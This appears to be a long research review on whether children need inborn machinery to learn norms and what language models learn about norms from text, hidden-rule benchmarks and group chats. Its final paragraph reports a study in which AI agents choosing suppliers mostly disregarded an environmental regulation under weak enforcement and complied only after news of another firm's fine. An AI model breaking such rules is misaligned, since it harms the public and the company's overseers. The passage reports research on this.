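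Heyes describes Tomasello's theory as positing a rich, inherited ability that is unique to humans but not specific to norms. But Monsó and Moore interpret the theory's adaptations for shared intentionality as including skills and motives for norms, which would bring it much closer to Sripada and Stich's view.

Defenders of the middle position point out that children protest selectively. Three-year-olds who objected when Max drew with a pen that was supposed to be a toothbrush hardly ever objected when he did so after declining to play. Drawing with a pen is a familiar action, so a simple preference for familiar actions can't explain the protests. But under Heyes's theory, children's expectations can depend on the situation. Drawing is surprising if an adult has just pretended to brush her teeth with the pen and Max says he will play the same game, but not if he says he would rather draw.

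A better test is an experiment, described by Rakoczy and Schmidt, in which children corrected the speaker when he described something falsely, but corrected the listener when he ignored an order. The mismatch between words and act was much the same in both cases, so surprise alone doesn't explain why children corrected different people. They seem to have understood who had got something wrong. Heyes could still say that children have learned from experience whom to correct in each case, but that explanation involves much more than a dislike of surprises.

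Heyes complains that researchers who favour shared intentionality mostly look for results that fit it, and rarely for results that would also contradict a particular rival. This is a fair description of many of the protest studies. The complaint also applies to her own theory, because expectations that adjust to any context can explain nearly any pattern of protest after the fact.

Heyes objects that children who have seen one adult do something once have too little evidence of a norm to be enforcing one. A nativist could also use this point to support the opposite view. If the children are thinking about norms, they have gone well beyond their evidence, which is what a poverty of the stimulus argument requires. The argument would still be incomplete, because three years of experience with objects such as spoons, toothbrushes and toilets may have taught them that most things have a right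 way to be used.

### Several ways to learn a norm

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that one kind of process underlies all norms. They recommend starting from "normative regularities", patterns of behaviour that community members maintain by rewarding people who conform or making life unpleasant for those who don't. How people learn and maintain each pattern is a separate question, and the answer may differ from norm to norm and from person to person.

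They describe five ways of learning norms. Somebody may tell you a norm, as a travel guide tells you how much to tip. You may work it out from what others seem to expect, for example when your companions suddenly look displeased. You may follow a rule of thumb, such as copying the majority. You may learn by reward and punishment, like someone who stands still on an escalator, gets jostled by people walking past, and starts walking too. Inheritance may also contribute, since people probably don't have to learn to care about babies from scratch, and norms about looking after them can build on that.

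Pluralism, the view that children learn norms through several processes, is plausible and explains why each camp can find convincing examples. But it doesn't settle whether children are born equipped for norms, because one of those processes could still be an inborn mechanism for them. It also doesn't predict which norms would depend on that mechanism.

Heyes wants to define the subject by behaviour and leave rules out. In a related commentary, Westra and Evans asked what people could be complying with, if not a rule. Heyes answered that compliant behaviour is whatever behaviour the group's reactions sustain. This is close to Westra and Andrews's definition, so the two sides barely differ on how to identify a norm.

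### Do babies already judge others?

Much of the dispute has turned to infants because toddlers have had time to learn. In a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, babies of six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character then pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given the choice, the babies tended to reach for the helper. In a later study by Hamlin and Wynn, a puppet tried to open a box with a toy inside, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the character who had helped it.

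Critics suggested that babies just liked whichever character they associated with the Climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the bouncing against a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference. This is consistent with babies understanding what the Climber wants.

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to replicate it in two attempts at the box experiment, each with different experimenters. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the hill experiment, but used animated videos and older infants. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for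 the helper, as expected by chance.

The largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication led by Lucca. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants with the hill scene, and 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, provided usable data. About 49 percent preferred the helper. A study of this size would almost certainly have detected a preference close to 75 percent. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

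That result is based on which character from the hill scene the infants reached for. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication that used a different story, about a ball, and measured where infants looked. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, since reaching gives each infant only one choice. The infants were also a little older than those in the large study, so the preference may appear towards the end of the first year.

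Kanakogi and colleagues also relied on gaze, but in their experiments looking steadily at a figure dropped a stone on it, and they interpreted longer looks at the aggressor as punishment. In the ball study, infants looked more at the helper, and the researchers interpreted this as preference. Both interpretations could be right, because looking had a violent consequence only in Kanakogi and colleagues' experiments. But an interpretation that changes with the set-up needs strong support, and their five experiments averaged only 24 infants each. After what happened with the hill scene, a large replication would be more useful than further small studies.

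Even a reliable preference for helpers would show only that babies like some characters better than others. Heyes cites computer models that suggest ordinary associative learning could produce such a preference. The failed replications remove what looked like the best evidence that babies judge others before they have had much chance to learn how. They don't refute Sripada and Stich, whose argument rests mainly on older children and adults.

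### What would tell the theories apart

Heyes proposes an experiment on protest in which the right and wrong moves are equally familiar, and which also varies how much children have been rewarded for copying. If protest depends on those rewards, that would support her account. The experiment would be more useful if it also varied whether there are signs of a norm, and whether the child plays the game with the adult or only watches. Sripada and Stich's theory predicts that signs of a norm will matter even when copying has never been rewarded. If norms grow out of shared intentionality, playing together should matter most, at least at first.

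Three-year-olds who had only watched a confident stranger at another table still objected when Max did things differently. So children that age don't need to share an activity with someone to learn a norm from them, although they may have needed to when they were younger. It would be better to test eighteen-month-olds, because researchers have seen children correcting others from about that age.

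Researchers could also record families at home from before a child's first birthday until the child first corrects somebody, counting the rebukes and approving remarks and measuring the time spent on joint activities. On Heyes's theory, children who are rewarded and corrected more should start correcting others sooner, while on Tomasello's, the amount of correction should matter less than how well the child can take part in joint activities. If children started at about the same age even in homes where hardly anyone corrected or praised them, nativists would have the poverty of the stimulus argument that they now lack. Because parents pass on genes as well as habits, the study would have to include adopted children or twins.

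## What a language model learns about norms from text

Language models offer another way to investigate whether a learner needs inborn machinery for norms. Developers don't build a norm system into a model, and no one objects to its behaviour during pretraining, yet finished models can estimate quite accurately how appropriate Americans find singing on a bus. Some researchers take this as evidence that a learner can pick up norms through general-purpose learning. Whether this tells us much about children depends on what the models learned from and exactly what they learned.

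### What people write down and what they leave out

Text contains several kinds of evidence about a norm such as keeping quiet in a library. A notice reads "No talking". A guidebook says that people whisper in libraries, the kind of generic sentence that children readily turn into a rule. In a short story, a man answers his phone at a reading desk and everyone turns to stare. In a novel, a woman lowers her voice as she enters, and the author doesn't explain it because readers already know why.

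The notice states the rule but doesn't show whether anyone obeys it. The novel shows what people do, but whispering might only be a habit. The short story is more informative because it contains both a violation and a response. *AI for identifying social norm violation* suggests that emotional language can help a program detect violations, because people everywhere may respond to them with similar emotions, such as guilt, even though norms differ between cultures. Stories like this also cover prohibitions, which a child can't learn just by watching people who obey them.

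People mostly write about what is unusual. A man who shouted on a bus may turn up in a dozen posts, while the passengers who sat quietly appear in none. A learner who treated text as a fair sample of behaviour would overestimate how often people shout on buses.

Other norms are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone, or are so tied to physical tasks that nobody spells them out. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Scheutz and others built a test around norms for cleaning, tidying and serving. In these tasks, a robot may not be able to tell which object someone means unless it knows what people normally expect.

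Pretraining text also contains no response to anything the model does. A child who pours juice on the carpet finds out at once what people think of it. A model gets descriptions of thousands of people being told off but is never told off itself, so it learns about norms only from how people respond to others.

### How much language each learner gets

Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 2,000 times the roughly 100 million that an average 12-year-old has encountered. If children hear language at a steady rate, a three-year-old who objects to Max's daxing has heard about 25 million tokens, and GPT-3 trained on about 8,000 times as many. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and later models have trained on far more text, so the ratios for current models are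 higher.

The ratios don't measure evidence about norms very well. When a father says "not there" and moves a muddy boot off the sofa, his daughter also sees the boot, the sofa and his face. A writer would need a paragraph to convey all that. A good deal of the text a model learns from, such as computer code and price lists, also has little to do with how people should behave. Still, these differences probably don't make up for a gap of several thousand times.

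Hillier and colleagues suggest that models may need so much text because they don't imitate as children do. A model in pretraining has only the words, while a child who copies someone also works out what that person is trying to do, and can use what she knows about the people around her to guess what they will say next.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The best-known evidence that models know everyday norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

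In 2025 the researchers asked four models, five times each, to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and averaged each model's answers. They then measured how far each model and each person was from the average human rating. If the average rating for crying on a bus was 4.5 and one participant gave it 6, that participant was off by 1.5. The mean absolute error is the average of these distances over all the scenarios that a person or model rated, so a lower figure is better.

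| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants it outperformed | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column matters because people could answer only in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals. Rounding made little difference.

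A more serious problem is that the models estimated an average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate an act is, they mostly report a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is partly true, but someone who can't stand singing on buses may give it a 1 while knowing that most people would give it a 4.

A model that estimates the average also has an advantage over people who give their own ratings. Suppose five people rate an act 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, and they differ from it by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3. A model that answers 5.5 is off by 0.5, which is closer than four of the five, although it may know no more about the norm than they do. Strimling and colleagues suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would be a much fairer comparison. Until someone does that, the study shows that models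 are very good at estimating average American opinion, but not that they understand American norms better than Americans do.

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, and GPT-5's for 91 percent. A model couldn't have done this using only a general ranking of behaviours, such as belching being worse than reading, because the same behaviour can be fine in one place and rude in another.

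### The mistakes models share

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, with estimates from about 6.1 to 7.5 against an average human rating of 4.57. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely depict the people sitting behind them.

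The models also rated mumbling at the movies between about 1 and 2, while people gave it 4. "Mumble" usually has a negative connotation, but in a cinema it is considerate to keep one's voice low. Three of the four models rated reading in church lower than people did, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a paperback during the sermon, while many people presumably thought of hymns and scripture.

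Strimling and colleagues think these errors may show a limit on what a learner can get from patterns in text. They may be right, but a scenario like "read in church" is ambiguous, and a slightly longer description might remove the error without giving the model any experience of churches. Some errors were also made mainly by one model. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while the other three models were within about 1.1 points of the human average of 7.72.

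### The same test in ninety societies

Despite the American result, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that text is not enough to learn every society's everyday norms. They used 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

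Within a single society, the models' estimates still correlated strongly with people's ratings, at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, so they usually showed which acts the society found more acceptable. But the estimates understated the differences between societies by more than half. They also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given act, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33.

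The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the actual differences between societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In general, the models did better with behaviour that people thought others might call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about these cultural differences. For example, visitors to a country get warnings about kissing in public, but few guidebooks describe where people there like to chat. This explanation is provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours, but the pattern is what we'd expect if models learn little about conduct that people rarely describe.

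Asking in the local language helped a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the differences between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia.

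The survey is limited because most respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about students in particular, its account of the differences was hardly more accurate. The models may also know more about these societies than their answers to these questions showed.

By contrast, an Algerian six-year-old may have no idea how Saudis feel about eating on a bus, but she has learned how the people around her feel about it from a tiny fraction of the language a model is trained on.

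### How much of this comes from pretraining

All the models that Strimling and colleagues tested had been through post-training, although they describe their result as showing what statistical learning from language can achieve on its own. In a common form of post-training, people write sample answers and compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The model therefore gets feedback on its own answers, which it does not get in pretraining.

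Few post-training raters are likely to have assessed answers about mumbling in a cinema, so most of the models' detailed knowledge probably came from pretraining. Post-training may still have helped them turn that knowledge into sensible ratings. Knowing norms and rating them seem to be different skills, because GPT-5's estimates followed the pattern of human ratings slightly more closely than GPT-4.5's but were further from the ratings themselves. Giving the 555 scenarios to models that have only been pretrained would test these explanations.

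*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared models before and after post-training on scenarios where they had to choose between a local custom and a personal preference. In one example, an Indian custom of waiting for the host conflicted with a guest's wish to start while the food was hot. Post-training made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom.

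The experiment suggests that post-training affects how much weight a model gives to a norm, and that different companies' methods shift that weight in different directions. If so, how well a finished model follows a custom is poor evidence of what it learned from text. The experiment doesn't test whether the models know the custom, because the scenarios gave them both options.

Borah and colleagues also put such scenarios to people in five countries. The models could match the majority's choice but were bad at reproducing how divided people were. Their best correlation with the spread and uncertainty of human answers was 0.24. Someone who relies on a model to learn a norm may therefore not find out how much people disagree about it.

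### People as pattern completers

Predicting what people do may be closer to following norms than it sounds. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people, too, act by completing patterns, as if each of us had a language model in our brain. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory and contrasts it with the view that people choose whatever benefits them most.

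On this theory, people faced with a choice in effect ask themselves what someone like them would normally do. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She recalls whatever seems relevant, for instance that she is hungry and likes apples. A prediction network in her brain, trained on all her past experience, takes in the scene and these memories and produces the most likely continuation, "Alice eats the apple". She does so, and the episode goes into her memory.

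If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, the most likely continuation changes and she eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she also leaves the apple alone, and she will recall that rule in many other situations with apples. But she doesn't need to remember a rule against eating plates, because her network would hardly ever predict eating one.

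Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of conventional sanctions, which include approval as well as disapproval. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared among people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Queueing, for example, is a norm less because people queue than because they conventionally frown at those who don't.

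In this theory, sanctions work mainly by informing people. If you tell a friend that something the prime minister did was inappropriate, the prime minister never hears about it, but your friend learns what you expect of prime ministers. Text is full of remarks like this, which would explain how a language model can learn what people punish without being punished itself.

The theory also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they follow but cannot state. People hold a new explicit norm in memory, much as a chatbot holds a user's instruction. With enough repetition, the norm can change the person's own neural network, as text changes a language model's during pretraining, and the person then follows it without thinking.

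The theory is attractive because it explains with one process why norms are often arbitrary, vary with the situation and mostly feel automatic. Its weakness is that almost any behaviour completes some pattern. If Alice eats the apple despite Bob's request, one can always say she was completing a different pattern, perhaps that of a selfish friend. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure someone's past experience and predict which pattern that person will complete.

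Like Heyes's account, it identifies norms by people's reactions and doesn't require anyone to think that others *ought* to do anything. A community of pattern completers could frown at queue-jumpers only because that is how people there usually react.

The theory explains little about how children learn their culture's norms. Leibo and colleagues start from adults who already know their culture, and explicitly take no side on how much of that knowledge is inborn. They assume that most of the network's basic wiring forms in early childhood, while children learn their first language, and changes only slowly in adulthood. They also mention how early children object to people who violate norms and punish them, but they take this from research on children, not from the theory.

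On Leibo and colleagues' account, precedent carries so much weight that one stranger pushing a block with a suction head should count for very little, but three-year-olds turned it into a rule. Leibo and colleagues could answer, much as Heyes or Nichols could, that the children had already learned a broader pattern from other objects and the stranger only filled in the details.

### Models as imitators

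In 2023, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik distinguished more sharply between children and language models. As Hillier and colleagues describe their view, language models are tools of imitation that can be powerful but can't surpass the people they imitate. Yiu and colleagues also criticised the claim that language models can reason about other people's beliefs and desires.

GPT-4.5's score is consistent with that limit, because the model could have achieved it purely by imitation. It came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants did. The text it learned from had millions of authors, and imitating a crowd can give a more accurate picture of what the crowd thinks than imitating any one member of it. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who call models a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", which describes this result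 well.

In mathematics, developers can take a model beyond imitation by rewarding it for answers that a computer has checked. Everyday norms have no such independent check, because whether you may sing on a bus depends on what people there accept. A model that perfectly imitated what they say about singing would therefore know the norm as well as anyone. The view that models learn by imitation also suggests that they should have trouble when a community enforces a norm that nobody has written about. This seems right so far, as *NormGym* (2026) found that models don't reliably use other people's behaviour and sanctions to revise their guesses about a norm.

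### Do language models show that children need no norm system?

An opponent of nativism might argue that language models predict norms well without any built-in machinery for them, so a learner can acquire norms through general learning abilities. On this view, we have no reason to suppose that children are born with anything more.

A language model starts without norm machinery. Before pretraining, its network contains nothing about people, let alone a norm database of the sort that Sripada and Stich propose. It is less clear whether finished models lack such machinery, because companies use post-training to make them behave acceptably. An argument about general learning should therefore rest on models that have only been pretrained, but nobody gave those models the 555 scenarios.

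Language models are good at predicting average opinion in the United States and which acts any one society finds better or worse, but not at predicting how societies differ. Children who grow up in one place would have the advantage of local experience there.

More importantly, such a prediction is a descriptive expectation. A model that gives shouting in church a low score has predicted what Americans will say about it. The model could make that prediction whether it held that people ought to be quiet there or had no view at all. Similarly, an anthropologist can predict which foods a village will call disgusting without sharing the villagers' disgust.

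If models really have learned norms by general means, though, this would still support Heyes's view, because a poverty of the stimulus argument is harder to make when a learner has learned a lot from evidence alone. Leibo and colleagues cite Piantadosi's 2023 defence of language models against nativist arguments, which makes a similar point about how rich the learner's evidence is.

But it shows only that hundreds of billions of tokens contain enough evidence to learn norms from. A three-year-old learns from about 25 million, plus what she sees and how people respond to her. Researchers could train a model on only as much speech as a three-year-old hears, then test how well it predicts what people find acceptable. If it did well, that would be strong evidence that children could learn norms in the same way. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the model would have lacked the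 sights and reactions that children also learn from.

Another objection is that all the text was written by people who already had norms. If their norms depended on inborn mechanisms, a model trained on that text has learned from the products of those mechanisms, and its success can't show that they were unnecessary. This is a serious problem for using models to explain how norms began. It matters less for explaining how children learn them, because children also grow up among people who already have norms and benefit from whatever made those norms possible.

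The difference between predicting a norm and caring about it is harder to dismiss. Sripada and Stich's theory has to explain why a girl wants to take her shoes off indoors and feels an urge to tell off a guest who doesn't, and a model's accurate ratings of whether it is acceptable to wear shoes indoors explain neither the desire nor the urge.

Some studies test models on tasks closer to enforcing norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* asked 21 models to judge, from short descriptions, whether someone who had helped or refused to help another person was good or bad. All but one judged it bad to refuse to help a person in good standing. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examine whether models can predict who will enforce a norm and how, for example by public shaming or imprisonment.

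These are still answers to questions, whereas the three-year-olds objected to Max without being asked. They interrupted him, and some physically stopped him from tipping the board. A closer comparison would put a model in a shared task, let another participant break a rule, and see whether the model objected without being asked. Even then, a model that objected might have learned to do so in post-training, when people reward it for behaving in certain ways. Its objection would then be evidence of learning from rewards and reactions rather than from text. This is roughly how Heyes thinks children learn to object.

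Even a model that matched children in every respect would show only that general learning *can* produce a grasp of norms. Children might still be born with mechanisms that help them learn norms. Language models have weakened the claim that such mechanisms are necessary, at least for knowing what a community approves of, but they have done much less to explain why children care about norms.

Knowing many norms is also different from being able to learn a new one. The scenarios in these surveys all involve familiar acts in familiar places, so a model could answer from what it had already learned. *Reading the Room* (2026) avoids this problem by using 48 arbitrary norms, chosen because they are unlikely to appear in pretraining text, so a model can only discover them from how a community behaves.

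## How language models handle a norm their text did not contain

A made-up game like daxing is useful to researchers because no child can have learned its rules at home. An invented norm is useful in research on language models for a similar reason. No novel or guidebook mentions a group whose members write "plok" instead of "therefore", so a model that starts writing "plok" after joining such a group has learned it from the other members.

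Normative competence is the ability to work out, from interaction, which behaviours a community enforces. A model can estimate what Americans think of singing on a bus from what it learned in pretraining, so that task doesn't require normative competence.

### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, released in October 2026, Andrea Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence with debates about difficult multiple-choice questions. Two members of the debating group, both running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano, start with information about the group's norm that the newcomer, Google's even smaller Gemma 3 4B, lacks. The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the members' reasoning, so it can benefit from fitting in.

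Everyone first answers the question alone, then exchanges messages for three rounds. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the members share their answers and reasoning. If it doesn't, they write only "No response." No one tells the newcomer which rule it broke. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

Each of the 48 communities had its own norm. Thirty-eight of the norms required some feature of an ordinary written answer, such as a lightning-bolt emoji, exactly three paragraphs or a greeting at the start. The other ten used invented words, such as "plok". Some of the required behaviour was familiar. One norm, for example, was to open with "Great question!", as chatbots often do. But a model could not have learned from pretraining that this community required it.

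The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies. It rarely followed the norm and got fewer than 30 percent of the questions right. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a separate component for norms.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The newcomer's instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, with no mention that the group might have a rule. The instructions for most of the added components did mention this, so the better results with those components could be due partly to the hint.

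The failure without a hint is still interesting, because the three-year-olds who watched a stranger use a suction head inferred a rule without any hint. However, the children weren't trying to answer exam questions at the same time, and doing so would have left them less attention for other people's habits.

### Adding a component for norms

The added component, which Wynn and colleagues call a normative module, edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it. They built four versions:

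- Direct Edit shows a model some transcripts of the members' debates and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- The Contrastive module compares the members' messages with messages from the newcomer that they refused to answer.
- The Theory of Mind module keeps a record of what each member seems to believe the norm is.

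Direct Edit worked best, and its messages followed the norm 61 percent of the time on average. The choice of model inside the module mattered as much as the design. Across the four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 percent, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35 percent. With Infer + Edit, Gemma reached 63 percent, while the other two reached only 6 and 12 percent.

Results also depended heavily on the kind of norm. Modules followed norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase 61 percent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 percent of the time. A model with a low score may still have inferred the rule, for example that "true" must appear exactly twice, but miscounted. The Contrastive module was at a further disadvantage because its editing instructions required plain text without special characters, while a third of the norms required a symbol or an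 emoji.

Other results are harder to explain by the difficulty of the rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the norm of beginning its messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed the same norm with the word "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time. If a child could learn to push a block with a red stick but not with a blue one, we would doubt that she had understood the game.

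### Copying the members' quirks

Communities also have habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual members quirks, such as adding a star or the word "velmish". These quirks had no effect on whether members answered the newcomer. A newcomer with normative competence would follow the norm and ignore the quirks.

The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which could take refusals into account, still copied quirks, but somewhat less. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified it correctly, but its description of the norm also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The description assigned lightning bolts to mark paragraphs and stars to mark secondary points in lists.

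Wynn and colleagues interpret this as indiscriminate imitation. That is unsurprising for Direct Edit, because its instructions ask it to match the way the members write. Infer + Edit works only from examples of members following the norm, so it has no examples of what happens to someone who leaves out a quirk. It could still detect from the examples that only one member writes "velmish".

Copying everything is also sensible as long as there is no penalty for it. A newcomer that includes both the lightning bolt and the star gets an answer, while one that drops either risks getting none. But if it always includes both, it never finds out that the star was unnecessary. This is much like the "copy all, refine later" explanation of overimitation in children. Only a test that penalizes unnecessary copying can therefore show whether a model can refine what it copies.

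### When copying is costly

To put the newcomer at a disadvantage if it copied the members, the researchers limited it to 200 words and gave the members quirks that took many words. One quirk was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another was to set out the reasoning as a timeline with at least six dated entries. Copying the sonnet would leave the newcomer little room for an answer. Both the newcomer and its module had information about the limit.

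Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model until then, lost more than half of its performance on both. The models that had previously copied the most quirks lost the most, and Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the models kept copying.

That is the most likely explanation, but it relies on the effects of copying rather than a count of copied sonnets. Long quirks also fill the transcripts with irrelevant text, which could make a single lightning bolt harder to spot even for a model that didn't tend to copy the quirks.

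Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy selectively and models don't, citing the preschoolers in the 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, who copied a useless action less when it destroyed someone else's property. But the children in Lyons and colleagues' races kept copying even though it slowed them down. Copying under a word limit seems closer to copying in a race than to destroying property, because it wastes a limited resource without harming anyone. On that comparison, the models behaved rather like the children in the races.

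### Do only models mistake a quirk for a rule?

Three-year-olds also treat one person's quirk as a rule, sometimes even when that person is visibly improvising. A language model shows much the same tendency, called promiscuous normativity, if it treats "velmish" as compulsory because one group member wrote it.

Turner and colleagues found that children also sometimes give too little weight to other people's reactions. The claim that models differ from children because they attend to behaviour and neglect enforcement therefore needs better evidence.

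Unlike the models in this experiment, children take account of whether a person seems confident and acts on purpose. A quirk in a written message gives few signs of either. For example, a star looks just as deliberate whether the group requires it or one member likes stars.

A fairer comparison would give children the same problem. Two puppets could each put on a hat before speaking, and one could also tap the table. Both would answer only a child wearing a hat. If four-year-olds put on the hat but didn't tap, they would have done what the modules couldn't. If they did both, researchers could make the tapping tiresome and see whether the children stopped. The studies of children that Wynn and colleagues cite mostly concern useless steps, which isn't quite the same as telling an enforced rule from an unenforced habit.

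### Stronger models in a café

The debate experiment has other limits. Its newcomer was a small model, all the debates used questions from one test, and every norm concerned the wording or layout of a message. *NormGym* (November 2026) tests stronger models on a different kind of norm. The newcomer moves around a simple map of a café with up to nine other characters and has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden rule might require everyone to leave by the left door, or to move only on even-numbered turns. When anyone breaks the rule, a red X visible to all appears on that character.

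The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the rule and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then uses its final guess in new situations where the shortest route would break the rule. To succeed, it must finish the task without ever breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar café |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% |
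| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the rule stated in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a rule once it had one, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 percent in new settings, such as a library or a pharmacy, which was almost as high as its score in the café. This suggests it had learned something more general than a safe path through the café.

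The human figure may overstate the gap because it counts only the best person's result on each norm. Fifty adults each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

*NormGym* also tests whether a model can tell a rule from a shared habit. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. On six of the eight, the model still succeeded every time, and it never mistook the habit for the actual rule. These were its eight best norms, so the test probably overstates its ability. Still, at least one strong model can sometimes separate a rule from a shared habit, which a small model in the debates could not reliably do.

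Strong models still infer rules that don't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final written guesses, 43 percent of the separate rules were spurious, and many of these were rules against entering some area. Such extra rules often do no harm, because a character that avoids a corner for no reason can still order a coffee. Promiscuous normativity may be tolerable in children for the same reason, since a three-year-old loses very little by believing in a few unnecessary rules about spoons.

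Models also seem to adapt to rules of conversation. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as meeting bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. After a rebuke, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or changed its tone 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Mistral Medium 3.1. Models responded more often to direct criticism than to mockery.

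Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the four open models, tended to make fewer mistakes after their first one if they had seen more examples of the norm before it. Jacniacki and Bilski take this as a sign that the two models learned from the examples. The same pattern could also appear if a norm happens to suit the way a model usually writes, because the model would then make its first mistake late, after many examples, and few mistakes after that. These norms also resemble real group habits, so the models may have recognised some of them from pretraining.

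### Learning from what happens to others

Children can learn about prohibitions by seeing other people get into trouble, but the models in *NormGym* made poor use of such evidence. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that characters mustn't come within six squares of someone from another group. It saw others come that close 173 times without getting a red X, but revised the guess only when it got an X itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on that and their own experience.

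The researchers tried to train this ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The best version's score on norms it hadn't seen in training rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, and the model got much better at judging whether another character's move broke a rule. But it still barely revised its own guesses after seeing others' violations.

Models that already know a rule can respond strongly to news that another party has been punished. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had models choose suppliers for a company. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 percent of the time. This rose to 92 percent when its instructions included news that another company had been fined. The same news had little effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the model that complied least.

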